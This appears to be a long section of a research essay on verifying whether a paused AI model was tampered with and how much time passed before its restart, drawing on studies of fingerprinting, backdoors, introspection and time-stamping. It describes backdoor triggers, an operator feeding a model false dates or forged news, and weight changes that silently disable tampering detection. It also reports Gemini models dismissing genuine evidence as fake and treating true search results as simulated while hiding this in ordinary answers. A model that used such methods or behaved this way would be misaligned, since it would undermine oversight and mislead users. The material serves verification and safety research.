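Later methods are designed to work with less information or fewer queries. *SDBF* (2025) is for services that return only a label, and looks for images near a boundary where the model's decision changes especially steeply. For language models, *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed sensitive fingerprints for detecting tampering through an API. The same group's next method, *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), selects prompts for which a small change in the weights would most alter the probabilities of the model's possible answers. It treats detection as a statistical test because a language model can give different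 answers without any tampering.

Keeping these tests secret may not fully protect them. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found that, for image classifiers, the properties that make a query sensitive can also let a dishonest provider recognise it.

### A challenge set for the restart

A verifier could also use a larger number of less specialised prompts. These form a challenge set, which the verifier keeps secret and runs before the pause and again after the restart.

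In December 2026 the auditor could write 200 prompts and run them on the machine where it has already hashed and loaded the checkpoint. It would record several answers to each prompt, along with the probabilities of the possible next tokens. It would publish a commitment to the prompts and results, so that nobody could later accuse it of choosing prompts to suit its conclusion. On 1 July 2028 it would send the prompts to the restarted service, mixed in with ordinary requests. An operator that knew the prompts could train another model to pass, so the auditor should not reuse a prompt after sending it.

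Recorded probabilities let an auditor detect small changes with far fewer requests than text answers alone. Suppose the original model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, and the restarted one 72% of the time. If the API reports probabilities, the auditor can see this difference in a single request. If it returns only text, the auditor needs about 8,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a shift from 60% to 80%, about 80 answers from each would be enough.

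With 200 prompts, the auditor can't just test each one separately. At a 5% risk of a false alarm per prompt, an unchanged model would fail about ten of them. A permutation test avoids this by treating the whole set as one comparison:

1. The auditor chooses a measure of how far apart two groups of answers are, and applies it to the old and new answers.
2. For each prompt, it mixes the old and new answers together, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance again.
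3. It repeats the shuffling 999 times.

If the system is unchanged, the labels "old" and "new" are meaningless, so the real distance should look like any of the shuffled ones. If at most nine of the 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the auditor can reject the claim that nothing has changed. An unchanged system has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged this way.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared statistical tests for this kind of audit on a million answers from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions. A fairly simple comparison of the texts, using about ten answers per prompt, typically detected an altered version 77% of the time. The same test found that, in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. Such a difference could come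 from quantization or a software fault as well as from fraud.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, one provider's supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed from those of the official models. A separate fingerprinting method also pointed to a mismatch, which strengthens the finding. But the paper warns that passing the test would not certify that a provider serves a model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

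The face-recognition backdoor shows how much such a test can miss. The altered model recognised people correctly unless they wore the glasses, so no number of photographs without the glasses would have exposed the false identification. A language model could have a similar backdoor that responds only to one obscure phrase. It would pass the test unless a challenge prompt happened to contain the phrase or the retraining had visible side effects.

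The test can also fail when the weights are intact. A new system prompt, chat template or temperature would change the answers, as would a new filter like the one Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5. A failure alone would not show which of these had changed, or whether the weights had.

### Why unchanged weights give different answers

He, Zhang and Lee expected no false alarms from their test because an unchanged image classifier always gives the same output for the same image. Large language models on busy servers can give different outputs for the same prompt, even with random sampling turned off.

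The same model can give different answers to the same prompt partly because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the result is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,001. A language model performs billions of such additions for every token, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

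*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the varying order of the additions mainly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software may divide up the additions differently depending on the number of requests. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The company asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

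After the company rewrote the relevant calculations so that they no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26. That slowdown would be a drawback in everyday service but hardly matters for 200 test prompts. If the operator ran the challenge set with such software, on the same type of chip and at the same precision as in December 2026, a single different token would be evidence of a change. New chips or an 8-bit conversion would bring back small numerical differences, and the auditor would again need statistics.

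Faults in the serving software can have much larger effects. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained why some Claude models had given worse answers in August and early September that year:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.
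- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A change in how the software chose the next token exposed a compiler fault, which could make it miss the most probable one. This affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to other models, including Claude Opus 3.

Anthropic attributed all of this to its infrastructure, and nothing in the account suggests altered weights. Someone comparing answers from July with those from late August might still have concluded that the company had replaced a model. Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the faults, partly because they overlapped and affected different machines in different ways.

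A challenge set could also have missed them. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers and each was routed independently, an auditor sending 50 prompts would have had a 67% chance of having none misrouted. But follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so one tester might have seen many bad answers while another saw none. An auditor should therefore spread its prompts over several days and accounts.

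Before the pause, the auditor should also measure how much an unchanged system's answers usually vary, for example by running the challenge set on ten different days in December 2026. A difference in July 2028 is suspicious only if it is clearly larger than that variation. If it is, the auditor can ask for the files and use their digests to check whether the weights have changed.

### Whether a model can recognise itself

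The restored model might check its own identity, in place of the auditor, by reading old answers and judging whether it wrote them. Evidence on whether models can do this is mixed.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson and colleagues (2024) later asked ten models to pick out their own answers from several alternatives, but found no general ability to do so. The models tended to choose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of its source. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ten newer models on text that the ten had generated. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models mostly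 guessed that a text came from the GPT or Claude families, perhaps because these are the best known.

The studies used different tasks, so GPT-4's result may well be genuine. But even perfect recognition would only show that the style matched. A model restored from the November 2026 checkpoint would probably write almost exactly like the final version, as would a copy that had been secretly retrained a little. The operator also chooses which old texts the model reads.

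A model can also be trained to recognise text as its own. Panickssery and colleagues raised two weaker models' accuracy at this task to over 90% with 500 training examples. An operator could use the same method to make a substitute model claim the original's writings as its own. A model's sincere statement that an old text sounds like its own work is therefore weak evidence that it is the same model.

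A secret phrase seems more promising. Before the pause, the operator could train the model to answer an odd question with four random words. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes this kind of fingerprint as a trigger prompt paired with a target reply. Choosing the four words from a list of 2,048 gives about 18 trillion combinations, so a correct answer is very unlikely to be luck.

The answer proves that someone who knew the phrase helped prepare the system. The operator knew it, and could train it into another model or put it in the system prompt. An auditor could avoid this by training the phrase into the model inside a trusted execution environment and keeping it secret. The training has to happen before anyone records the checkpoint's digest, because it changes the weights. A correct answer in July 2028 would then be good evidence of lineage, at least the first time, but afterwards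 the phrase would be in the operator's logs.

The correct response to a secret phrase would still not show that a model is unchanged, since the model might still give it after a good deal of further training. A wrong response is also hard to interpret. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) note that fine-tuning, quantization or even a different prompt can easily disrupt such secret pairs of phrase and response. Their alternative spreads a coded signature over many ordinary yes-or-no questions, so that the owner can recover it even if some answers change. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) train a model on 100 ordinary texts and later check whether it still gives them unusually high probabilities compared with reworded versions. This identified 97% to 100% of the texts in unmodified models. Both methods are better proof of ownership than a single phrase because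 their marks are harder to remove, but this also makes them less useful for detecting small changes, as with weight fingerprints.

The phrase is even weaker evidence for the model than for the auditor, because the model needs something to compare its answer with. The operator may have supplied any correct phrase that appears in the prompt. If the model relies on memory instead, retraining could have altered both the phrase and the model's confidence in it, since both come from the same weights.

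Inspecting the weights would avoid this circle, but a model can't do that by thinking, because the weights are not part of its input. Writing them out as text would not help much, because at three tokens per number, a trillion parameters would fill a one-million-token context window three million times. A tool that hashed the files would be a far better test than any phrase or style, but the model would still have to trust that the operator's machines ran it faithfully.

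## Evidence of elapsed time and world events: Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told an early version of the model that it was 2025. The model replied that he was trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and images from 2025, it called them all fake. It argued that an AI had written real Wikipedia entries and pointed to tiny details in Google's image results as proof. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reprints his account.

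Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model wrote that its "internal clock was wrong" and confirmed headlines it had earlier dismissed. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* adds the model's explanation that its training data ended in 2024. Karpathy suspected that his early version also had an outdated system prompt.

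The model had rejected genuine articles. It then accepted the same stories from the search tool, although it couldn't check the tool any better than it could check Karpathy. Nobody tried giving it invented search results, but an operator that controls the tool could supply them, and the model might well have accepted those too.

Access to search does not always correct a model's mistake about the date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes queries from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro had search but still treated true results as fiction. In its reasoning about one question, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and took the correct date in its prompt as a further sign that someone was testing it. It nearly always gave a reasonable answer anyway, so a user who read only the answers would not have noticed the problem. An earlier model had the same fault. In *Gemini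 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that the model blamed a 2025 date on a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, it apologised and then placed April 2025 about a year in the future.

The hypothetical model's knowledge would be further out of date. If its training data ended in mid-2026, the gap would be two years when it restarted on 1 July 2028.

### What models know about the date

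van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's sense of the present in two ways. The simpler was to ask for the current year, using ten different prompts. The other was to look at verb tense. If a model reads "In 1960 there", the next word will probably be "was". If it reads "In 2040 there", it will probably be "will". The researchers tried each year in turn and compared the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the second group was more likely is the year that the model's grammar implies.

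In 13 models without chat training, the implied year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data. The year a model names when asked comes from later training. Two versions of the open model OLMo 2 gave scattered answers before chat training, but afterwards both consistently named 2023, the year their training data ended.

The researchers then put a line in the system prompt stating the current year, and tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model that had seen such lines in training named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Its implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said. Other models varied a good deal:

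| Model | Named the stated year | Tense matched the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, trained with a year in the prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B, ordinary training | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Retraining was not much better at changing both the year the model named and the year its verb tense implied. The researchers made eight versions of the small model by shifting every year in its chat training data by a fixed amount. All eight named the new year almost exactly, but only one used a tense that matched it. Editing the weights directly moved the year implied by the tense to within six years of each target, but left the named year at 2022 or 2023.

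The year a restored model names is therefore no evidence of the date, since the operator can usually change it with one sentence. Verb tense is harder to change, but it reflects the age of the training data, so it would be the same on 1 January 2027 and 1 July 2028. An auditor who can see the model's word probabilities might still use tense to detect retraining. The year implied by the small OLMo 2 model's verb tenses rose from 2021 to 2023 when a second stage of training used different data. If a paused model's implied year had moved from 2026 to 2028, somebody had probably trained it on newer text, though this check would miss light retraining.

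van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether the mismatch makes a model suspicious of a true date. It might be part of what happened with Gemini, but so might the missing training data or the old prompt.

A model cannot learn from any of this how long it has been off. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model computes nothing while it waits for input. A pause of 547 days therefore looks the same to the model as a pause of one second. The model can learn about the wait only from what arrives next, either from a stated time or by guessing from the length of the text.

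The same researchers tested which of these clues models rely on. They showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. With no other information, the models mostly chose the longer text, which was usually right. The researchers then added timestamps that showed the longer answer taking less time. The reasoning model QwQ-32B followed the timestamps 99.2% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when it also saw each answer's length in tokens. Llama 3.1 8B followed them only 47.7% of the time without the lengths and 16.3% with them.

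Wang and colleagues count following the timestamps as correct. That was right in their test, because a busy computer can take longer to produce a short answer than a long one. At a restart, though, a model that follows timestamps can be misled by whoever writes them, and the better reasoning models in this test would have been the easiest to mislead with a false log.

Models also neglect time when nobody draws attention to it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which time passed between messages. The models often failed to account for the elapsed time when deciding whether to look something up again, so they relied on old results too much or too little.

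Models also depend on clocks to estimate their own working time. In experiments from 2026, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex predicted how long tasks would take, and on the tasks they completed well, they were off by an average factor of about 3 for one and 10 for the other. When they estimated the length of a finished session, they were almost always right if they had a tool that returned the elapsed time, and only slightly off if they could read the timestamps in their own logs. Removing the timestamps from a bare transcript doubled the errors. A log from before the pause would help a restored model date its last working session, but it would contain nothing about the 547 days that followed.

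### What a beacon value proves

The drand network is a randomness beacon, a public service that issues signed, unpredictable values in rounds at fixed intervals. Unless enough of the network's nodes collude, a valid signature for a round shows that the round's scheduled time has arrived.

Suppose the model has kept three facts from before the pause, namely the network's public key, its starting time and its interval of three seconds. On 1 July 2028 the operator gives it a round number N and the signature for that round. The model, or a tool working for it, checks the signature against the key and calculates:

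time of round N = starting time + 3 × (N − 1) seconds

The whole pause spans 547 × 24 × 60 × 60 ÷ 3, or 15,753,600 rounds.

A value from the network gives only the earliest possible date. The network publishes every value and old ones remain valid, so the operator can present last year's value as today's, though not next year's.

A beacon can help enforce a promise not to restart the model before a certain date, but not a promise to restart it by then. If the operator secretly restarts the model on 1 March 2027 and claims that the pause has run its full length, it needs the beacon value for 1 July 2028. That value will not exist yet, because the network will have completed only 1.7 million of the 15.75 million rounds. But if the operator leaves the model off until 2031, it can show the value for 1 July 2028 and claim to have restarted the model on time.

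Measuring the length of the pause requires evidence of both its start and its end. Suppose the model recorded a beacon value just before it stopped, but the operator had supplied an old one, from 1 November 2026. If the operator then restarted the model on 1 May 2028, the recorded value and the restart value would be 547 days apart, although the pause was 61 days shorter than that. The operator could not hide that the restart value was for 1 May, so it is safer to promise a calendar date for the restart than a number of days.

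### Signed time and dated digests

A time service can give better evidence of the current time. The verifier sends a nonce and the service signs it together with the time, so the verifier can reject a reply from last year because it lacks the new nonce.

This works very well for a regulator, although a regulator with its own clock hardly needs to ask for the time. If two seconds pass on that clock between the question and the reply, the signed time is at most two seconds old.

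A model has no clock, so it can't tell how long a signed reply was held before delivery. The operator can forward the nonce on 1 July 2028, receive the signed reply at once, stop the model, and deliver the reply in 2029. The model will read a valid reply to its own fresh nonce and conclude that it is still July 2028.

The operator can also make the model repeat a nonce. A model chooses a "random" number the way it chooses any other word, using a random-number generator on the operator's server. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a server can make a model give exactly the same output a thousand times. An operator could therefore start the model in March 2027, note the number it picks, and save the signed reply. If the operator repeated the session in July 2028 with the same random settings, the model would choose the same number and accept the old reply.

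If an operator goes this far, a signed time proves no more to the model than a beacon value does. The signed time still cannot be later than the actual time, as long as the time service is honest. Asking several independent services would reduce the risk of relying on a dishonest one.

A published digest instead sets the latest date on which a document could have been written. If a document's digest appears in a newspaper or a witnessed public log on 1 January 2027, the document already existed on that day. It may be years older, but it can't have been written later and backdated.

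The operator can use the two kinds of evidence together to bracket an event in time. When it restarts the model, it writes a record that includes the beacon value for midnight on 1 July 2028, and it puts the record's digest in the public log the next day. Nobody could have written the record before the beacon value existed or after the digest was logged, so an outsider can date the record to within a day without trusting the operator's clock.

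The same method lets the outsider establish a minimum length for the whole pause. The root in the log shows that the checkpoint existed by 1 January 2027, and the beacon value shows that the restart record was made no earlier than 1 July 2028. At least 547 days therefore separate the checkpoint from the restart record, though a copy of the model could have been running throughout.

### News as evidence

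A person who woke from a long coma would look out of the window, read a newspaper and telephone a friend rather than ask for a signature. A restored model with web access could similarly look up election results, share prices, weather records and scientific papers, and check whether they agree.

Agreement among records is some evidence that they are real, because real records depend on one another. To fake the result of a football match, a forger would have to change the league table, match reports, player statistics and supporters' comments, then keep them consistent with the next week's match. The model could also choose what to look up, so the forger would not know in advance which details to prepare.

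How surprising a claim seems gives a model little evidence about whether it is true. BusinessGhana reports that Gemini, once it had search, was surprised by Nvidia's $4.54 trillion value and the result of the Super Bowl, among other things. Both were true, but a forger could have invented equally surprising claims, or duller and more believable ones. A model with no knowledge of 2028 cannot tell from one article about that year whether the article is real or forged.

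Some public records are hard to forge because producing them takes so much computing. The digital currency Bitcoin adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and the world's miners make an enormous number of guesses to solve the puzzle for each block. A pause of 547 days covers about 79,000 blocks, whose 80-byte headers total 6.3 MB. A tool could check that each header follows from the one before and add up the computing work they represent. To fake the whole chain at the same difficulty, an operator would need roughly as much computing as the miners used.

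The easiest way to deceive the model about the date is to show it real but old data. An operator could copy a large part of the web in March 2027 and show the model that copy in July 2028. The copy would be consistent because nothing in it was forged, and its Bitcoin headers would stop in March 2027. As with the beacon, it is hard to make the date look later than it is but easy to make it look earlier.

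A model's deployment also affects how far it can rely on the outside world. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests a way for companies to offer AI systems later rewards for safe and useful work. The company would sign contracts with people the AI trusts, who would promise to spend the money as the AI asks. One reader objected that the AI could not tell whether the company had signed anything or was faking the AI's surroundings.

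Nardo replied that this was a big problem without a clever solution, and distinguished tight from loose deployment. In a tight deployment, the company filters and edits what the AI reads and writes, and perhaps its internal processing. Text may reach the AI only as a paraphrase in a fixed format. In a loose deployment, the AI navigates the internet by itself, handles images and sound, and might control a robot. Nardo thinks that a company has too much power over a tightly deployed AI's beliefs for the company's promises to be credible, but that a loosely deployed AI's surroundings are too complex to imitate. For example, a video call with a trusted person is much harder to fake than an email from them.

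The video call resembles a nonce in that the model can ask a question nobody expected, which a recording could not answer.

The difference probably won't carry much weight for long, because generated text, voices and video keep getting cheaper. A long pause makes the problem worse. An operator in July 2028 would have forging tools from 2028, while the paused model would have learned what fakes look like from data that ended in 2026. The operator could even use a newer model to write the 18 months of news and keep the details consistent. Better forgery also makes honest evidence less convincing. Gemini could dismiss Karpathy's genuine articles as AI-generated only because AI was by then able to produce such articles.

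Loose deployment also makes an AI harder for people to monitor. Another reader in the same discussion warned that giving models more direct access to the world would create huge new risks. Nardo accepts this trade-off and does not propose loosening controls merely to make promises credible. If the operator paused a model because it was dangerous, restarting it under tight controls is the sensible choice, but the model will then have little independent evidence about anything.

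Nardo also came to think that credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from legal or cryptographic devices. Evidence of how people behave appears throughout a model's training data, where it is hard to fake. That may give a model reason to trust certain people, but it still needs to verify that a message comes from them.

### What each method needs from the model

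Every method so far assumes that something on the model's side has escaped the operator's control:

| Evidence | What the model needs | What the operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon value | The network's key and schedule, remembered from before the pause | Present an old value as current |
| Signed reply to a nonce | The service's key and a source of randomness that the operator cannot repeat | Delay the reply |
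| Dated digest | An untampered copy of the log and the witnesses' keys | Prepare the document long in advance |
| News and web records | Untampered search tools | Show an old copy of the web, or forge a new one |

The remembered key matters most for the first two. If the operator can replace the key, the operator can set up its own beacon and sign values for any date. The operator can edit a key stored in the model's saved notes. A key learned in training is not safe either, since van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year a model gave by retraining it on altered data.

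An outside verifier can close part of this gap. If the digest recorded on 1 January 2027 covers the saved notes as well as the weights, a regulator can confirm that the key in the notes is still the original. Attested hardware could generate the nonce and run the signature check, so that the operator could not reuse a nonce or alter the result without being noticed. The regulator would then have good reason to think that the model had received genuine evidence, though the model itself would see only a line of text to that effect.

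Operators can also make a model more or less likely to accept such a line. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts what it learned, such as a prompt claiming that crabs are fictional. For developers who want the model to stay with the supplied material, Google provides a sample instruction that makes the context "the absolute limit of truth". This instruction is useful for summarising a company's documents, but it would also help an operator deceive a restored model with a false date and a few invented articles.

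An honest operator has the opposite problem, because the model may reject its true evidence, as happened with Karpathy's. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested teaching models in advance that their knowledge will fall months behind and that the news will surprise them, as it would a person returning from a long stay in a cave. The operator in the example could do this before it records the checkpoint's digest in January 2027. This would probably reduce the model's confusion in July 2028, but a model that expects to be surprised should also be easier to fool.

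## Tampering that also disables detection: experiments on introspection

A restored model uses its weights to judge everything it receives, from a beacon value to a news story. If the operator changed the weights during the pause, the change may have affected its judgement too. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that after a thousand edits to its stored knowledge, a language model answered multiple-choice questions as well as before but was substantially worse at choosing which retrieved document to believe.

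In introspective detection, a model reports interference based on its own processing, without needing outside evidence. But it would be checking its weights using those same weights, so the tampering could also have damaged its ability to detect the change.

### Thompson's compiler

The classic form of this problem involves a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to hide a back door in one. Ken Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, and his method had three steps:

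1. He changed the compiler's source code so that, when the compiler translated Unix's login program, it secretly made the program accept a password of his choice.
2. He added code that recognised when the compiler was translating its own source, and inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He translated this source code once, installed the result, and deleted both changes from the source.

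From then on, the installed compiler was compromised even though the source code was clean. A suspicious programmer could read every line of the source and find nothing wrong, and if they recompiled it, the installed compiler would put the back door into the new copy. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who run programs they can't trust.

According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of programming notes, Thompson actually carried out the attack on colleagues. The source code looked normal, but a mistake in the hidden code made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Someone in another department noticed the growth, which exposed the attack.

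A model that inspects itself is much like a programmer who relies on the installed compiler. But Thompson could write exact instructions for hiding his change, whereas nobody can edit a trillion weights precisely enough to make a model deny any tampering. An operator would have to use training, or edits whose effects they only partly understand. Whether that would work depends on how well models notice interference and how easily a change can stop them from noticing it.

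### Noticing an injected concept

Most experiments on introspection alter a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next while the model processes text. Unlike the weights, activations change with each prompt.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine Claude models could notice a concept added to their activations. For a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations in response to a request to talk about dust, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the list to its activations at one layer while it replied, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before writing the word itself, and then name the concept.

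Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to notice one. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found that the injections did not make it more inclined to say yes.

The failures matter more than the successes for verifying a restart. In one trial where the word "ocean" was injected, the model denied noticing any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Random lists of numbers, which represent no particular concept, were harder to notice even when they were much stronger, and the model reported them in 9 of 100 trials. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injection. Real tampering would come without a warning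 and would probably not resemble a single familiar word.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to Thompson's attack. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional, so the second change hid the first.

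Lindsey thinks the ability may grow as models improve, so Claude models newer than Opus 4.1, which dates from 2025, may do better. Smaller open models often do worse. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B answer yes more often to any question, which fully explained its apparent success at detecting them. But when the injection was in an early layer, it could identify which of ten sentences had received it up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, taking over 78,000 measurements, and found that none could detect better than chance whether something had altered its computation.

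Ferrara also trained a simple classifier to read the activations directly. In the two models where he calibrated the injections most carefully, it recognised an injection 95.8% and 75% of the time. The activations of these models therefore contained evidence of interference that did not show up in their answers.

### Altered words and altered reasoning

The same gap appears when someone changes a model's text. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with another word, such as "scarf", while the model was writing it. He tested 19 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each answered 100 simple questions with 101 different replacements.

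After each swap, Cetoli measured how improbable the next few words of the answer were under the model. Improbability rose in all 19 models, so the swap had disturbed every one of them. Most replies then became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place, but under 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been replaced. The remarks usually gave an invented, innocent cause, such as an attempt to be playful or a typing error in the user's question.

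Cetoli did not warn the models, and other language models judged the replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the invented explanations suggest that self-checking may be unreliable. A restored model that behaves oddly because of tampering may sincerely report that it made a small mistake.

Warning models that their reasoning may have been altered helps them detect changes only a little. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, studied four large open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers altered half of these chains of thought and asked the models which ones had been changed. Guessing would give 50%, and in early trials without a warning, the models did no better than that. Models that had been warned did modestly better, but often not by a statistically significant margin, even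 when the researchers had deleted the whole second half of the reasoning or substituted another model's reasoning.

The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to other models' reasoning. They seem to have looked for anything strange, without any special knowledge of how they think. When the researchers inserted one irrelevant step and told the models so, the models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. When the researchers reworded or removed a step instead, the models almost never found the change. These results suggest that a restored agent would also miss a plausible edit to its saved notes.

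### Small changes that raise or lower detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains part of how detection works in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. By default, certain patterns of activity in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, push the model to answer no. An injected concept sets off many weaker signals in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer yes.

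The researchers tested this by forcing the gates back to the levels they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model still named the right concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before. The model had lost much of its ability to report the interference but kept most of the information about it.

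Other changes increased detection. Gemma's trained refusal of some requests depends largely on one direction in its activations. Removing this direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, probably because the same training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, but it also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers also trained a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added at one layer. It raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts not used in its training, with no false alarms.

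Ordinary training can create or destroy the ability to notice injections. An early version of the open model OLMo claimed to notice injections more often when there were none than when there were. The researchers then trained it to prefer the better answer in each of 5,000 pairs, which left its detection rate 14.4 percentage points above its false alarm rate. When they reversed the preferences, its detection rate was 21.8 points below. The pairs were a random sample of general training data, so someone could describe such training in a log without mentioning introspection.

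Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to detect injected concepts. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, improved its detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%, and no model produced a false positive on clean inputs.

This success was narrow. A trained Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of concepts when the researchers built the injections as they had in training, but only about 1% when they used a different mathematical method that produced unfamiliar directions. It detected none of the random directions. A tamperer who knew the training method could therefore choose a change the model would miss.

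Detecting interference did not help the models resist it either. In another test, the researchers injected a push toward a wrong answer to a factual question. All five models gave the wrong answer more often after the training than before it. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also measured what happens when someone partly undoes the training. They kept only a share of the changes it had made to Gemma's weights:

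| Share of the change kept | Injections noticed | General knowledge test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |
| 70% | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 50% | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0% | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |

In this case, a change to the stored weights reduced detection from 95% to 0%, while the model became much better at everything else. Someone who compared only its test scores before and after would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

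The operator may be able to disable detection without changing the weights. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the early part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The probability that it said yes was 0.3%. The signal for yes was strong in the later layers, but the last two or three layers suppressed it. Adding a document to the prompt that explained how introspection might work raised the probability to 39.9%, while false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An operator that writes the restored model's system prompt could look for text that reduces its accuracy in this way.

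### Changes to the weights themselves

All of these experiments tested whether models could detect altered activations or altered text, but tampering during a pause would alter the stored weights. An injected concept is a sudden disturbance that can be compared with the rest of the model's processing, whereas a changed weight affects every calculation from the moment the model starts, leaving no unaffected processing for comparison.

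Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested one such change in *Anosognosia in LLMs*. Anosognosia is a condition in which people with brain damage are unaware of their own impairment. The researchers stored the weights of four open models at 8-bit and 4-bit precision instead of 16-bit. They asked each version, in 240 wordings, whether it had an anomaly, whether anyone had reduced its precision, and how many bits its weights used.

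The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit ones did. Some 4-bit models answered differently, but with no consistent pattern, and the researchers attribute this to general damage. Showing the models their own writing did not help. But a simple classifier that read the activations could tell the three versions apart with nearly 100% accuracy after the first layer with reduced precision.

Izawa and colleagues then trained an adapter to help the models report their precision. Models with the adapter always answered correctly for the conversion method used in its training, but they always answered "16-bit" when other methods had converted them to 8 bits. If the hypothetical operator secretly converted its checkpoint to 8 bits by an unfamiliar method, a model with this adapter would report that nothing had changed.

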